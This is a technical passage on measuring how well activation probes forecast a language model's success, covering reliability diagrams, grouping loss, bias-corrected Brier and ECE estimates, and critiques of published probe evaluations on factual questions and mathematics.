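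*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020), an earlier version of the paper, used simulations to compare isotonic curves with fixed bins and equal-count bins. The isotonic curves were closest to the true curve at every sample size. But the simulated forecasts were all calibrated, so the true curve always rose, as the method assumes. If a probe gives its highest forecasts to easier prompts than its middling forecasts, an isotonic curve shows a flat stretch where the true curve falls. The ends of the curve also need care, because with one rollout per prompt, the curve starts at 0 whenever the prompt with the lowest forecast happens to pass.

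The method also works for failure frequencies. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) extends it from yes-or-no outcomes to other kinds of data. If every prompt has one forecast and the same number of rollouts, the isotonic curve through the failure frequencies is the same as the curve through the individual outcomes, because merging depends only on averages.

### Consistency bars

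Even a perfectly calibrated probe will have points off the diagonal, because each bin holds a limited number of outcomes. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars, which show how far a calibrated probe's points would fall from the diagonal by chance. The evaluator treats each forecast as the prompt's true failure probability, simulates a pass or failure from it, and recalculates the failure frequency in each bin. After many repetitions, the middle 90% of a bin's simulated frequencies forms its bar.

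For a bin of 50 prompts that all have a forecast of 0.3, the 90% bar runs from 0.20 to 0.40, so an observed frequency of 0.38 is weak evidence against the probe. With 500 prompts, the bar shrinks to about 0.27 to 0.33, and 0.38 would be strong evidence. With ten bins, a calibrated probe will have about one point outside its 90% bar on average, so one such point is little evidence of miscalibration.

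Consistency bars lie around the diagonal, while confidence intervals lie around the observed points and show which true failure rates are compatible with the data. Dimitriadis and colleagues provide both as continuous bands for isotonic curves. They caution that their methods assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases, but repeated rollouts on the same prompt break that assumption.

### What repeated rollouts add

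A bin's average failure frequency is the same in expectation whether the evaluator runs each prompt once or ten times. Ten rollouts per prompt also show how much failure rates vary within the bin.

Suppose two bins each contain 100 prompts, with an average forecast and an average failure rate of 0.5. In one bin, the model fails half the time on every prompt. In the other, it always fails on 50 prompts and never on the other 50. With one rollout per prompt, both bins produce about 50 failures and a point near the middle of the diagonal, so the diagram doesn't distinguish them.

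With ten rollouts per prompt, the evaluator can plot each prompt's failure frequency as a faint dot at its bin's position on the horizontal axis. The dots for the uniform bin cluster around 0.5, with about two thirds from 0.4 to 0.6. The split bin has 50 dots at 0, 50 at 1 and none in between. A forecast of 0.5 is the best possible for every prompt in the uniform bin, but it is off by 0.5 for every prompt in the split bin.

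The cloud in the uniform bin comes entirely from binomial noise. Subtracting the noise, with the same estimate as for the squared error, leaves the grouping loss:

Grouping loss in a bin = variance of q-hat − average of q-hat(1 − q-hat)/(K − 1)

In the uniform bin, the expected variance and the expected noise are both 0.025, so subtracting the noise leaves 0. The split bin has a variance of 0.25 and no noise, which leaves 0.25. For probe B's 800 prompts with a forecast of 0.25, the expected result is 0.0525 − 0.015 = 0.0375, the same as with two rollouts per prompt.

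The formula needs an adjustment when forecasts vary within a bin. If an evaluator puts all of probe A's forecasts up to 0.5 in one bin, the failure rates in that bin have a variance of 0.0375, even though probe A forecast each one correctly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that binning can inflate grouping loss this way but never reduce it. They fit a smooth calibration curve, estimate the inflation from how much the curve varies inside each bin, and subtract that estimate.

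Perez-Lebel and colleagues also draw a "grouping diagram", which plots a separate success rate for each region of a bin. With repeated rollouts, an evaluator can plot a success rate for each prompt instead. Reading the prompts with the highest and lowest rates in a bin may then show what the probe has missed.

### Resampling by prompt

Extra rollouts on a prompt add less information about the average failure rate than new prompts do. For the invented prompts, the correlation between two rollouts on the same prompt is 0.414. With N prompts and K rollouts each, the equivalent number of independent outcomes is

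NK / (1 + (K − 1) × correlation) = 10,000 / 4.73 ≈ 2,100

Treating all 10,000 rollouts as independent would give a standard error of 0.0049 instead of 0.0106, and an interval less than half as wide as it should be. Even unlimited rollouts on these 1,000 prompts would give only as much precision as about 2,400 independent outcomes. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, cites work in which standard errors that accounted for repeated sampling were more than three times the naive ones.

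Resampling whole prompts gives the correct interval. The evaluator samples 1,000 prompts at random from the original 1,000, allowing repeats, keeps all ten rollouts of each, and redraws the diagram. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each point gives its interval. Xi and colleagues calculated their intervals this way, with 5,000 resamples of questions. If a benchmark contains several versions of the same problem, the evaluator should resample whole families of prompts.

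The correlation of 0.414 is for the whole set, and it can be very different within individual bins. The 1,000 rollouts in the uniform bin are effectively independent, but the 1,000 in the split bin provide only as much information as 100 independent outcomes, because all ten rollouts on each prompt have the same result. Resampling prompts accounts for this automatically.

Consistency bars are harder to adapt because calibration fixes the average failure rate at each forecast but not how much individual prompts' rates vary around it. If the evaluator simulates ten independent rollouts per prompt at the forecast rate, the bars will be right for the uniform bin but about a third of the correct width for the split bin. Using one rollout per prompt for the bars solves the problem but wastes data. The evaluator can instead resample prompts and check whether the interval around each point includes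 the diagonal.

### Errors in REL, RES and ECE

REL squares the gap between forecast and observed frequency, so noise in either direction increases it. Ferro and Fricker (2012) showed in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score* that the usual calculation overestimates REL and underestimates UNC. RES is usually too high, because noise spreads the bins' failure frequencies apart, but it can be too low. If a probe perfectly separates prompts that always fail from prompts that never do, the bins have no noise, and RES equals UNC, so it is too low on average.

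For one rollout per prompt, their correction is

Corrected REL = REL − Σ (n/N) × f(1 − f)/(n − 1)

Corrected RES = RES − Σ (n/N) × f(1 − f)/(n − 1) + F(1 − F)/(N − 1)

n is the number of prompts in a bin, f is the bin's failure frequency, and F is the overall failure frequency. Corrected UNC also goes up by F(1 − F)/(N − 1), so the three terms still add up to the same total. With repeated rollouts, the evaluator can replace f(1 − f)/(n − 1) with the sample variance of the failure frequencies of the bin's prompts, divided by n, and replace F(1 − F)/(N − 1) with the same calculation over all N prompts. Ferro and Fricker proved that no correction can remove all the bias.

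*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on 100 simulated sets of 250 forecasts, with a true REL of 0.0338 and a true RES of 0.0292. The uncorrected estimates of both were too high by 0.0032 on average, or about a tenth. After correction, REL was too low by 0.0012 and RES by 0.0003. This bias is proportionally larger when a forecaster is nearly calibrated. For ten years of daily forecasts of unusually warm days in Dresden, the correction reduced REL from 0.0009 to 0.0004. A corrected REL can be slightly negative, which indicates no detectable miscalibration.

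Uncorrected values also exaggerate what recalibration could achieve. The European centre's rain forecasts for Niamey had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the average. Their REL, calculated from the isotonic curve, was 0.066, which suggests that recalibration would improve the score to 0.200. But the curve was fitted to the same 92 days used to calculate these scores. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* warns that such estimates are too optimistic, so the score on new days would probably be worse than 0.200.

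Binning causes another discrepancy when forecasts vary within a bin. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the full equation is then

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV is the average variance of the forecasts within bins, and WBC is twice their average covariance with the outcomes. Putting probe A's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 in one bin and 0.9 in another gives a REL of 0, a RES of 0.0676 and a UNC of 0.2356. REL − RES + UNC is then 0.168, which is probe B's Brier score, because this binning removes the difference between the two probes. WBV is 0.03 and WBC is 0.06, so adding WBV and subtracting WBC gives probe A's true score of 0.138.

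Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the sum of the usual three terms exceeded the true Brier score of 0.19 by as much as 25%. They recommend including the two extra terms in resolution (RES − WBV + WBC), which made resolution much less sensitive to the number of bins. For probe A, this formula gives the correct resolution, 0.0976.

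Noise also inflates ECE, because ECE averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel. The table gives the approximate ECE a perfectly calibrated probe would get from noise alone if its forecasts were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each prompt had one rollout.

| Prompts | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.032 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 1,000 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

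Xi and colleagues saw the same effect with a real probe. Its ECE was 0.015 on 10,000 rows of trivia results, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500 rows. The Brier score and AUROC were more stable. The model's badly calibrated stated confidence had an ECE of 0.178 on the full set and 0.191 on one of the subsets, so the probe's ECE was 12 times lower on the full set but only 5 times lower on that subset. Noise adds little to ECE when the calibration gaps are large and mostly in the same direction, so small samples raise the ECE of a good probe proportionally more than that of a bad forecaster.

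Resampling prompts doesn't remove this bias, because each resample adds its own noise. In a separate evaluation by Xi and colleagues, a probe had an ECE of 0.014 with an interval from 0.010 to 0.026, which extends three times as far above the estimate as below it.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes that tests using uncorrected calibration error reject well-calibrated models too often. It describes a correction for ECE that simulates new failure frequencies around the observed ones, measures how much the extra noise raises the ECE, and subtracts that increase from the original ECE. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a recalibration from four fifths of the data, measures how much it improves the forecasts for the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been held out once. Because the recalibration is tested on data it wasn't fitted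 to, any noise it has fitted tends to reduce the measured improvement.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) points out that no estimator can reliably recover the true calibration error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data. An evaluator comparing probes should at least use the same prompts, rollouts and number of bins for each, and report the consistency bars or the expected ECE of a calibrated probe alongside the result.

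### The step from a thresholded target

A diagram can also look wrong because the evaluator turned failure rates into yes-or-no labels. Suppose a probe forecasts every failure rate exactly, and the evaluator labels a prompt as a failure if the model fails on it more than half the time. The table shows how many prompts at each forecast would get that label if the evaluator used the true rate, and how many would if the evaluator used ten rollouts.

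| Forecast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as failures, true rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Labelled as failures, ten rollouts | 5% | 17% | 38% | 63% | 85% |

If the labels come from the true rates, the calibrated probe's diagonal becomes a step from 0 to 1 just above a forecast of 0.5. If they come from ten rollouts, noise rounds the step into an S-shaped curve. On the 1,000 invented prompts, labels from the true rates would give probe A an ECE of 0.22, even though its forecasts are perfect.

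The S-shaped curve looks much like probe C's, whose forecasts really are too close to the middle. An evaluator who confused the two and recalibrated probe A would push its correct forecasts towards 0 and 1. Plotting the unthresholded failure frequencies distinguishes the two probes, because only probe A's points return to the diagonal.

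## A published evaluation on factual questions

The invented prompts had known failure rates, but an evaluator of a real model has to infer failure rates from rollouts. Xi and colleagues collected ten graded answers to each of 4,000 factual questions from each of two open reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The same probe looks excellent when an evaluator scores it against single outcomes from this data, but much less accurate when the evaluator checks its forecasts question by question.

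### The questions and the probe

Xi and colleagues used four sets of 1,000 test questions with short answers. TriviaQA contains trivia, EntityQuestions contains simple questions about named people, places and works, and NQ-open contains questions that people typed into Google. The fourth set, called SimpleQA here, comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a filtered and corrected version of an older benchmark of short questions that models have to answer from memory. OpenAI designed the original to be hard, and GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50% on it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Qwen's answers were right 73% of the time on TriviaQA, 44% on NQ-open, 27% on EntityQuestions and 7% on SimpleQA.

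In each rollout, the model wrote its reasoning, then its answer, then its confidence from 1 to 100. A larger language model graded the answers, and a human check of 199 gradable answers found one grading error. The probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token before the answer. It was trained on about 10,000 rollouts, each labelled right or wrong, from other TriviaQA questions. It was not trained on the other three sets.

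Both the probe and the model forecast success here, so "confidence" means the forecast probability that an answer is right.

The reasoning often contains the answer by the time the probe reads the hidden state. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the correct answer appeared in Qwen's reasoning in 76% of rollouts. When it did, the final answer was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% otherwise. So the probe may partly be checking an answer the model has already written down, the same problem Kirin ran into. The grading also counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and a probe that reads the end of the reasoning can presumably predict these failures easily.

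For Qwen, Xi and colleagues tried 1,760 combinations of layer, type of activation and training setting, and chose one from layer 24 of 40 using only TriviaQA questions. Forty combinations had Brier scores within 0.005 of the best on those questions, so the scores gave little basis for choosing among them. On EntityQuestions, the chosen probe had an ECE of 0.014, while the worst of the forty had 0.079. On SimpleQA, the figures were 0.075 and 0.132. All forty were far better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, but the chosen probe's calibration on new question sets was partly due to luck.

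### What one answer per question can show

An evaluator needs only one graded answer per question to calculate the three Murphy terms. These are the results for Qwen.

| Question set | Forecast | Brier score | REL | RES | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Probe | 0.081 | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| TriviaQA | Stated confidence | 0.184 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.194 |
| EntityQuestions | Probe | 0.097 | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 |
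| EntityQuestions | Stated confidence | 0.455 | 0.297 | 0.040 | 0.207 |
| NQ-open | Probe | 0.177 | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 |
| NQ-open | Stated confidence | 0.416 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.249 |
| SimpleQA | Probe | 0.076 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 |
| SimpleQA | Stated confidence | 0.532 | 0.480 | 0.001 | 0.067 |

UNC differs slightly within a question set because some rollouts had no usable confidence number. For stated confidence, the combined terms differ from the Brier score by up to 0.017, which Xi and colleagues attribute to forecasts that vary within bins.

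On TriviaQA, about half of the probe's advantage over stated confidence comes from better calibration and half from better resolution, so recalibration can close only about half the gap. Xi and colleagues tested this by fitting an isotonic curve to the stated confidence. This lowered the stated confidence's ECE from 0.178 to 0.013, about the same as the probe's 0.015, but lowered its Brier score only to 0.128. Its AUROC stayed at 0.825, compared with 0.948 for the probe. An evaluator comparing only the ECEs would have rated the two forecasts equally good.

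Qwen's stated confidence was least accurate where its answers were most often wrong. On the 100 TriviaQA questions where its stated confidence was lowest, that confidence averaged 0.675, but only 14% of the answers were right. The probe's average on the same questions was 0.191.

The most impressive result is on EntityQuestions, where Qwen's accuracy was 27%, compared with 73% on TriviaQA. Nobody adjusted the probe for the change, but its REL still rounded to zero and its resolution was half of UNC. A probe that had learned only Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA would have been badly overconfident.

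Xi and colleagues also trained a small neural network on the same activations to see whether the linear probe was missing information. The network's Brier score was 0.082 on TriviaQA, against 0.081 for the linear probe, and 0.166 on NQ-open, against 0.177. So the linear probe misses little that this network could find on TriviaQA, and perhaps somewhat more on NQ-open.

### Low scores without knowledge

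Qwen's probe gets its lowest Brier score, 0.076, on SimpleQA, where it is least informative. Qwen gets about 93.5% of these questions wrong, so a constant forecast of a 93.5% chance of failure would score 0.061. Compared with this kind of constant forecast, the probe reduces the Brier score by 59% on TriviaQA, by about half on EntityQuestions and by 28% on NQ-open, but increases it by 25% on SimpleQA. Ministral's probe does even worse on SimpleQA, scoring 0.116 against 0.059 for the constant forecast.

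Recalibration could remove the probe's REL of 0.019 on SimpleQA, but its Brier score would then be 0.057, only 7% better than the constant forecast. The Brier score is low because the outcomes are easy to predict on average, and the probe adds very little information about which questions Qwen will get right.

The AUROC on SimpleQA is 0.705, although the resolution is only 0.004. When successes are rare, a probe can rank questions fairly well and still find hardly any on which the model is reliable. Suppose a probe correctly separates a fifth of the questions, which the model gets right 20% of the time, from the rest, which it gets right 3.25% of the time. The overall accuracy would be 6.6%, the AUROC 0.72 and the resolution 0.0045, all close to the real figures. Even in the better group, four answers in five would be wrong.

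ECE doesn't detect this problem, because the constant forecast has an ECE of 0. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* measured the effect on 842 questions answered by smaller Qwen models, which were right 28% of the time. Recalibrated stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among ten sampled answers (0.033 against 0.068), but agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had the lower ECE because it stayed near the average, never going above 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations of model and task.

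The same confusion arises when the model nearly always passes the problems in a set. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, without retraining or recalibrating it. Among the 70% of rollouts with a readable confidence number, Qwen's accuracy was 94.4%.

| Forecast on MATH-500 | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.398 | 0.236 |
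| Stated confidence | 0.638 | 0.045 | 0.052 |
| Always 94.4% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.053 |

Stated confidence has a far better ECE and Brier score than the probe, but it barely improves on always forecasting 94.4%. The model usually states high confidence, which suits a set where almost every answer is right. The probe is much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its probabilities are far off. If they are too low throughout, they average about 0.55, and raising each one by 0.398 would cut the Brier score to about 0.078, which is still worse than the constant forecast. An evaluator would have to recalibrate the probe on graded mathematics problems to use its ranking as a probability.

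The probe's ranking transferred from trivia to mathematics, so the activations contain some signal of correctness common to both kinds of task. Its calibration transferred to EntityQuestions but not to mathematics, so Xi and colleagues claim calibration only for factual questions.

### Telling apart answers to the same question

Most of the probe's skill comes from recognising questions that the model can answer, so its overall AUROC of 0.948 overstates how well it tells apart right and wrong answers to the same question. For every question with both right and wrong answers among its ten, Xi and colleagues measured how often the probe gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one. They did the same for stated confidence and for the share of the ten answers that agreed with the one being scored.

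| Question set | Questions with mixed results | Probe, all answers | Probe, same question | Agreement, same question | Stated confidence, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| SimpleQA | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| All four | 1,019 | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |

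A forecast that depended only on the question would score exactly 0.5 in the same-question columns. The probe scores higher, so it detects something about individual answers. But it performs only about as well as counting how often an answer recurs, which requires no access to activations. For Ministral, counting was slightly better (0.669 against 0.637).

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that explains how the overall AUROC can hide weak ranking within questions:

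Overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between questions)

Here λ is the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. On TriviaQA, Qwen gave about 7,290 right answers and 2,710 wrong ones, which make almost 20 million pairs. Ten answers to one question can form at most 25 of these pairs, so the 266 mixed questions contribute at most 6,650, or 0.03% of the total. If the probe had ranked answers to the same question at random, its overall AUROC would have fallen by less than 0.0001. With one answer per question, λ is zero, and the AUROC does not measure ranking within questions.

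Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, use two questions, with ten answers to each, to illustrate the problem. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.9, but within each question it is 0.5. Zhou and colleagues then measured how certain five reasoning models were of each token they wrote. For every model and every measure of certainty they compared, the scores separated easy questions from hard ones better than they separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

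Bulut found a more extreme case among probes. He reconstructed a published type of probe that reads a model's hidden states after only four tokens of reasoning, using a public collection of 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems. The probe's overall AUROC was 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough right and wrong attempts to compare, its AUROC within problems was 0.496, no better than chance. Bulut also forecast the result of each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 from the results of the other attempts at the same problem, of which there was usually only one. This forecast used nothing from the attempt being predicted, but its AUROC was 0.873. A predictor can therefore have a very high overall AUROC without any information about the particular attempt.

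Xi and colleagues' probe reads much later, after the reasoning, and does better within questions. Its training may explain why it doesn't do even better. Most training examples are right answers to questions the model knows or wrong answers to questions it doesn't, so a probe could predict the labels nearly as well by detecting whether the model knows the answer as by detecting whether the given answer is right. *Inside-Out* (2025) cites this risk as a reason to train a probe only on questions the model answers correctly at temperature 0, taking wrong examples from other sampled answers, but does not test whether the risk is real.

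This weakness explains why choosing answers by probe confidence is only about as accurate as taking a majority vote. When Qwen answered each TriviaQA question 32 times, at least one answer was right for 87.9% of questions. Picking the answer with the highest probe confidence gave 77.8% accuracy, and a majority vote gave 77.1%. On NQ-open, the majority vote was more accurate, at 49.2% compared with 45.8% for the probe.

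Even good ranking within questions may not come from knowledge of the facts. Kirin used a probe to choose among four finished answers to each of 39 logic questions. The probe chose a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected from random choice. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether the model had hit its token limit, did so 35 times. An evaluator who finds a high AUROC within questions should run the same test with surface features before attributing the result to the activations.

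### The probe's worth in rollouts

Xi and colleagues also measured how closely the probe estimates a model's accuracy on each question. They split the 20 rollouts for each TriviaQA training question into two halves. From the first half, they estimated the question's accuracy both as the probe's average confidence and as the fraction of right answers. They compared both estimates with the accuracy in the second half and subtracted that half's sampling noise. The table gives each estimate's root-mean-square error against the question's true accuracy.

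| Source of the estimate | Qwen, 1 rollout | Qwen, 10 rollouts | Ministral, 1 rollout | Ministral, 5 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe confidence | 0.229 | 0.187 | 0.238 | 0.205 |
| Graded answers | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.260 | 0.115 |

With one rollout, the probe is slightly more accurate than the grade. But sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rollouts, so the error from grades falls quickly, while the probe's error hardly falls at all. The same square-root rule gives the number of graded rollouts that would match the probe:

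Equivalent rollouts = (error from one graded rollout / error from the probe)²

For Qwen, one probe reading is equivalent to (0.239/0.229)² = 1.1 graded rollouts, and the average of ten readings is equivalent to (0.239/0.187)² = 1.6. For Ministral, the average of five readings is also equivalent to 1.6. Averaging adds little because the probe makes much the same error in every reading of the same question. If the errors were independent, ten readings for Qwen would be equivalent to about eleven rollouts.

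Part of the single-reading error arises because a late probe is scored against the question's overall accuracy, so any variation between rollouts counts as error. Averaging ten readings removes most of this error, so 0.187 is the fairer figure.

The probe's REL on TriviaQA is tiny, but the probe can still be off by nearly 19 percentage points on a typical question, because REL leaves out grouping loss. Squaring that error (0.187) gives 0.035, almost all of which is grouping loss if REL is as small on the training questions as on the test questions.

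The test questions show some of this grouping loss. Xi and colleagues sorted the 1,000 TriviaQA test questions by the gap between the probe's average confidence and the share of answers that agreed. On the 579 questions where the two were close, the probe's confidence was within 0.003 of the accuracy. On the 109 questions where agreement was higher than the probe's confidence, the confidence was too low by 0.13 on average, and on the 312 where agreement was lower, it was too high by 0.06. These errors nearly cancel, leaving an average error of 0.004. An evaluator could therefore probably forecast better by combining the probe with answer agreement than by using the probe alone.

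The probe is still very informative despite its error of 0.187. Its average confidence on a Qwen question correlates at 0.87 with the measured accuracy, so it accounts for about three quarters of the variance in accuracy between questions. It can also score questions whose answers nobody knows. Grading a rollout requires an answer key, so 1.6 graded rollouts can't replace the probe on those questions.

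These figures may overstate the probe's accuracy, because they come from training questions, and the probe had learned from outcomes on many of them. Xi and colleagues avoided this in a second experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. They trained one probe on each half of the questions and used it only on the other half. For Qwen, the average of ten readings had an error of 0.255, compared with 0.066 for ten graded answers. By the square-root rule, one graded answer would have an error of about 0.21, so ten probe readings were equivalent to only two thirds of a graded answer. For Ministral, they were equivalent to about one graded answer. On separate test questions, the Qwen probe still had an ECE of only 0.030.

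Xi and colleagues also trained the models to state better-calibrated confidence, using the probe's confidence as labels. On the three question sets other than TriviaQA, the Qwen student trained on these labels had an average ECE of 0.113, compared with 0.227 for a student trained on the more accurate success frequencies.

Measuring these errors required repeated answers, but the repeats made the overall averages only slightly more precise. Roughly 71% of the variance in Qwen's TriviaQA outcomes comes from differences between questions, so with one answer per question the standard error of the average accuracy would have been only about 16% larger.

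### Wrong answers that never change

Xi and colleagues also used the MMLU experiment to test what happens when a model is wrong in the same way every time. They asked each of 1,502 test questions with the answer options in four orders, so that the correct option appeared once in each position, and sampled five answers per order. They then grouped the questions by whether Qwen's most common answer stayed the same across the four orders.

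| Most common answer | Accuracy | Probe confidence | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every order, and right | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.938 |
| Changes with the order | 0.420 | 0.573 | 0.848 |
| Same in every order, but wrong | 0.044 | 0.674 | 0.889 |

The probe was more confident on questions where Qwen gave a stable wrong answer than on questions where its answer depended on the order, although Qwen was almost ten times as accurate on the order-dependent questions. The probe's average confidence was even higher, at 0.71, on training questions that Qwen never answered correctly. The probe seems to respond largely to how consistently Qwen gives the same answer, which usually correlates with being right but does not here.

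An evaluator with only one answer per question would probably miss this. At a confidence of 0.674, about a third of answers should be wrong, so a single wrong answer would not be surprising. With repeated answers, the evaluator can see that the model fails on these questions about 96% of the time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found the same weakness in other models and on open-ended questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong answer at temperature 0. They then built two test sets with equal numbers of errors, one containing only self-consistent errors and the other only errors that varied between samples. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions, a probe's AUROC was 0.925 on the varying errors but 0.792 on the self-consistent ones. A method based on disagreement between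 samples fell from 0.882 to 0.461, slightly worse than guessing, so the probe can detect some stable errors that sampling alone cannot.

Tan and colleagues compared models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. As models improve, a growing share of their remaining errors could therefore be self-consistent ones, which probes detect least well.

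Some apparent stable errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which cause right answers to be marked wrong in every rollout. Xi and colleagues do not report how many of their stable errors arise this way. Wrong keys are unlikely to explain most of Tan and colleagues' cases, because if they did, a strong second model would tend to give the same "wrong" answers. On the questions where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made self-consistent errors, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

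The second model's activations can also help detect the errors. Tan and colleagues gave Qwen2.5's answers to the Llama model and combined a probe on Llama's activations with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in TriviaQA from 0.851 to 0.933. The improvement comes from what the Llama model represents, so it is not evidence that Qwen2.5 holds the missing information about its own mistakes.

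## A published evaluation on mathematics and code

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes to predict both success rates and pass-or-fail outcomes on mathematics and programming problems. They concluded that pass-or-fail outcomes are easier to predict than success rates, and that longer reasoning makes a model's success harder to predict from its activations. Their detailed results give little support to the first claim and only partial support to the second.

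### Two targets, two scores

Their probes predicted success from the activations at one of the last few tokens of the prompt. For success rates, they used ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights, and scored the predictions by Spearman's rank correlation. For pass-or-fail results, they used logistic regression and scored the predictions by AUROC. They chose the layer, token and penalty size on validation data, then tested the chosen probe once.

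The results for the two targets also come from different problems. The success-rate results are from E2H-AMC (AMC below), a set of problems from American school competitions. The pass-or-fail results for mathematics are averages over three other sets: MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and AIME 2025 (a harder competition).

Each AMC problem also has a human difficulty score, calculated from students' competition results. Two baselines used only the problem's text. One counted its words, and the other, TF-IDF, was a linear model that gives more weight to words few problems contain. The table shows rank correlations on AMC, with 50 rollouts per problem for the Qwen models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which has three reasoning settings.

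| Target and predictor | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | GPT-OSS low | GPT-OSS medium | GPT-OSS high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, probe | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Success rate, TF-IDF | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Success rate, length | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Human difficulty, probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Human difficulty, TF-IDF | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

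The probes predict human difficulty much better than they predict the model's own success rate. For the Qwen models, rollout noise can't explain the gap. With 50 rollouts, a perfect probe could reach a correlation of about 0.99 with the measured success rate if r, the share of outcome variance that lies between prompts, is 0.4. For GPT-OSS, noise probably explains some of the gap, because its success rates come from only five rollouts. The human scores come from many students and are the same for every model.

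### Whether pass-or-fail results are easier to predict

Lugoloobi and colleagues based this claim on correlations of 0.40 to 0.64 for success rates and AUROCs mostly above 0.7 for pass-or-fail results. These numbers cannot be compared directly, because guessing gives a correlation of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. Doubling the AUROC and subtracting 1 puts guessing at 0 and perfect ranking at 1. Their appendix also has AUROCs for majority votes on AMC, which allow a comparison on the same problems.

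| GPT-OSS setting | Correlation with success rate | AUROC, majority of 5 | Rescaled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.58 | 0.793 | 0.59 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.735 | 0.47 |
| High | 0.40 | 0.691 | 0.38 |

With the AUROC rescaled, pass-or-fail results no longer look more predictable. The table removes most of the reason to think they are, but it doesn't prove that the two targets are equally predictable, because a rescaled AUROC and a rank correlation are still different measures.

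As a target, a majority vote also depends less on luck than a single attempt does. On the invented prompts, probe A's AUROC would rise from 0.848 to 0.94 when scored against majority votes among five samples, if all the wrong answers to a prompt agreed. A higher AUROC for votes is therefore not evidence that the activations hold more information about votes than about success rates.

Another weakness of the comparison between greedy answers and votes is that it depends heavily on one small test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC was 0.84 on greedy answers and 0.76 on votes, and Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that deterministic answers are a less noisy target. But about four fifths of the difference comes from AIME 2025, where the AUROC was 0.911 on greedy answers and 0.712 on votes. That test has 30 problems, and the model's greedy answers were right on only two of them. On the 5,000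 MATH test problems, the two AUROCs were almost identical (0.837 and 0.838).

### Whether longer reasoning hides the signal

The main evidence for this claim is that the AUROC for majority votes fell from 0.78 at the low reasoning setting to 0.64 at the high one, while accuracy rose from 0.866 to 0.920. But the accuracies are for MATH alone, whereas each AUROC is an unweighted average over three test sets.

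| Test set | Test problems | AUROC, low | AUROC, medium | AUROC, high | Accuracy, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 | 0.866 to 0.920 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.900 to 0.944 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.400 to 0.933 |
| Average of these three | – | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 | – |
| AMC | 2,975 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.603 to 0.837 |

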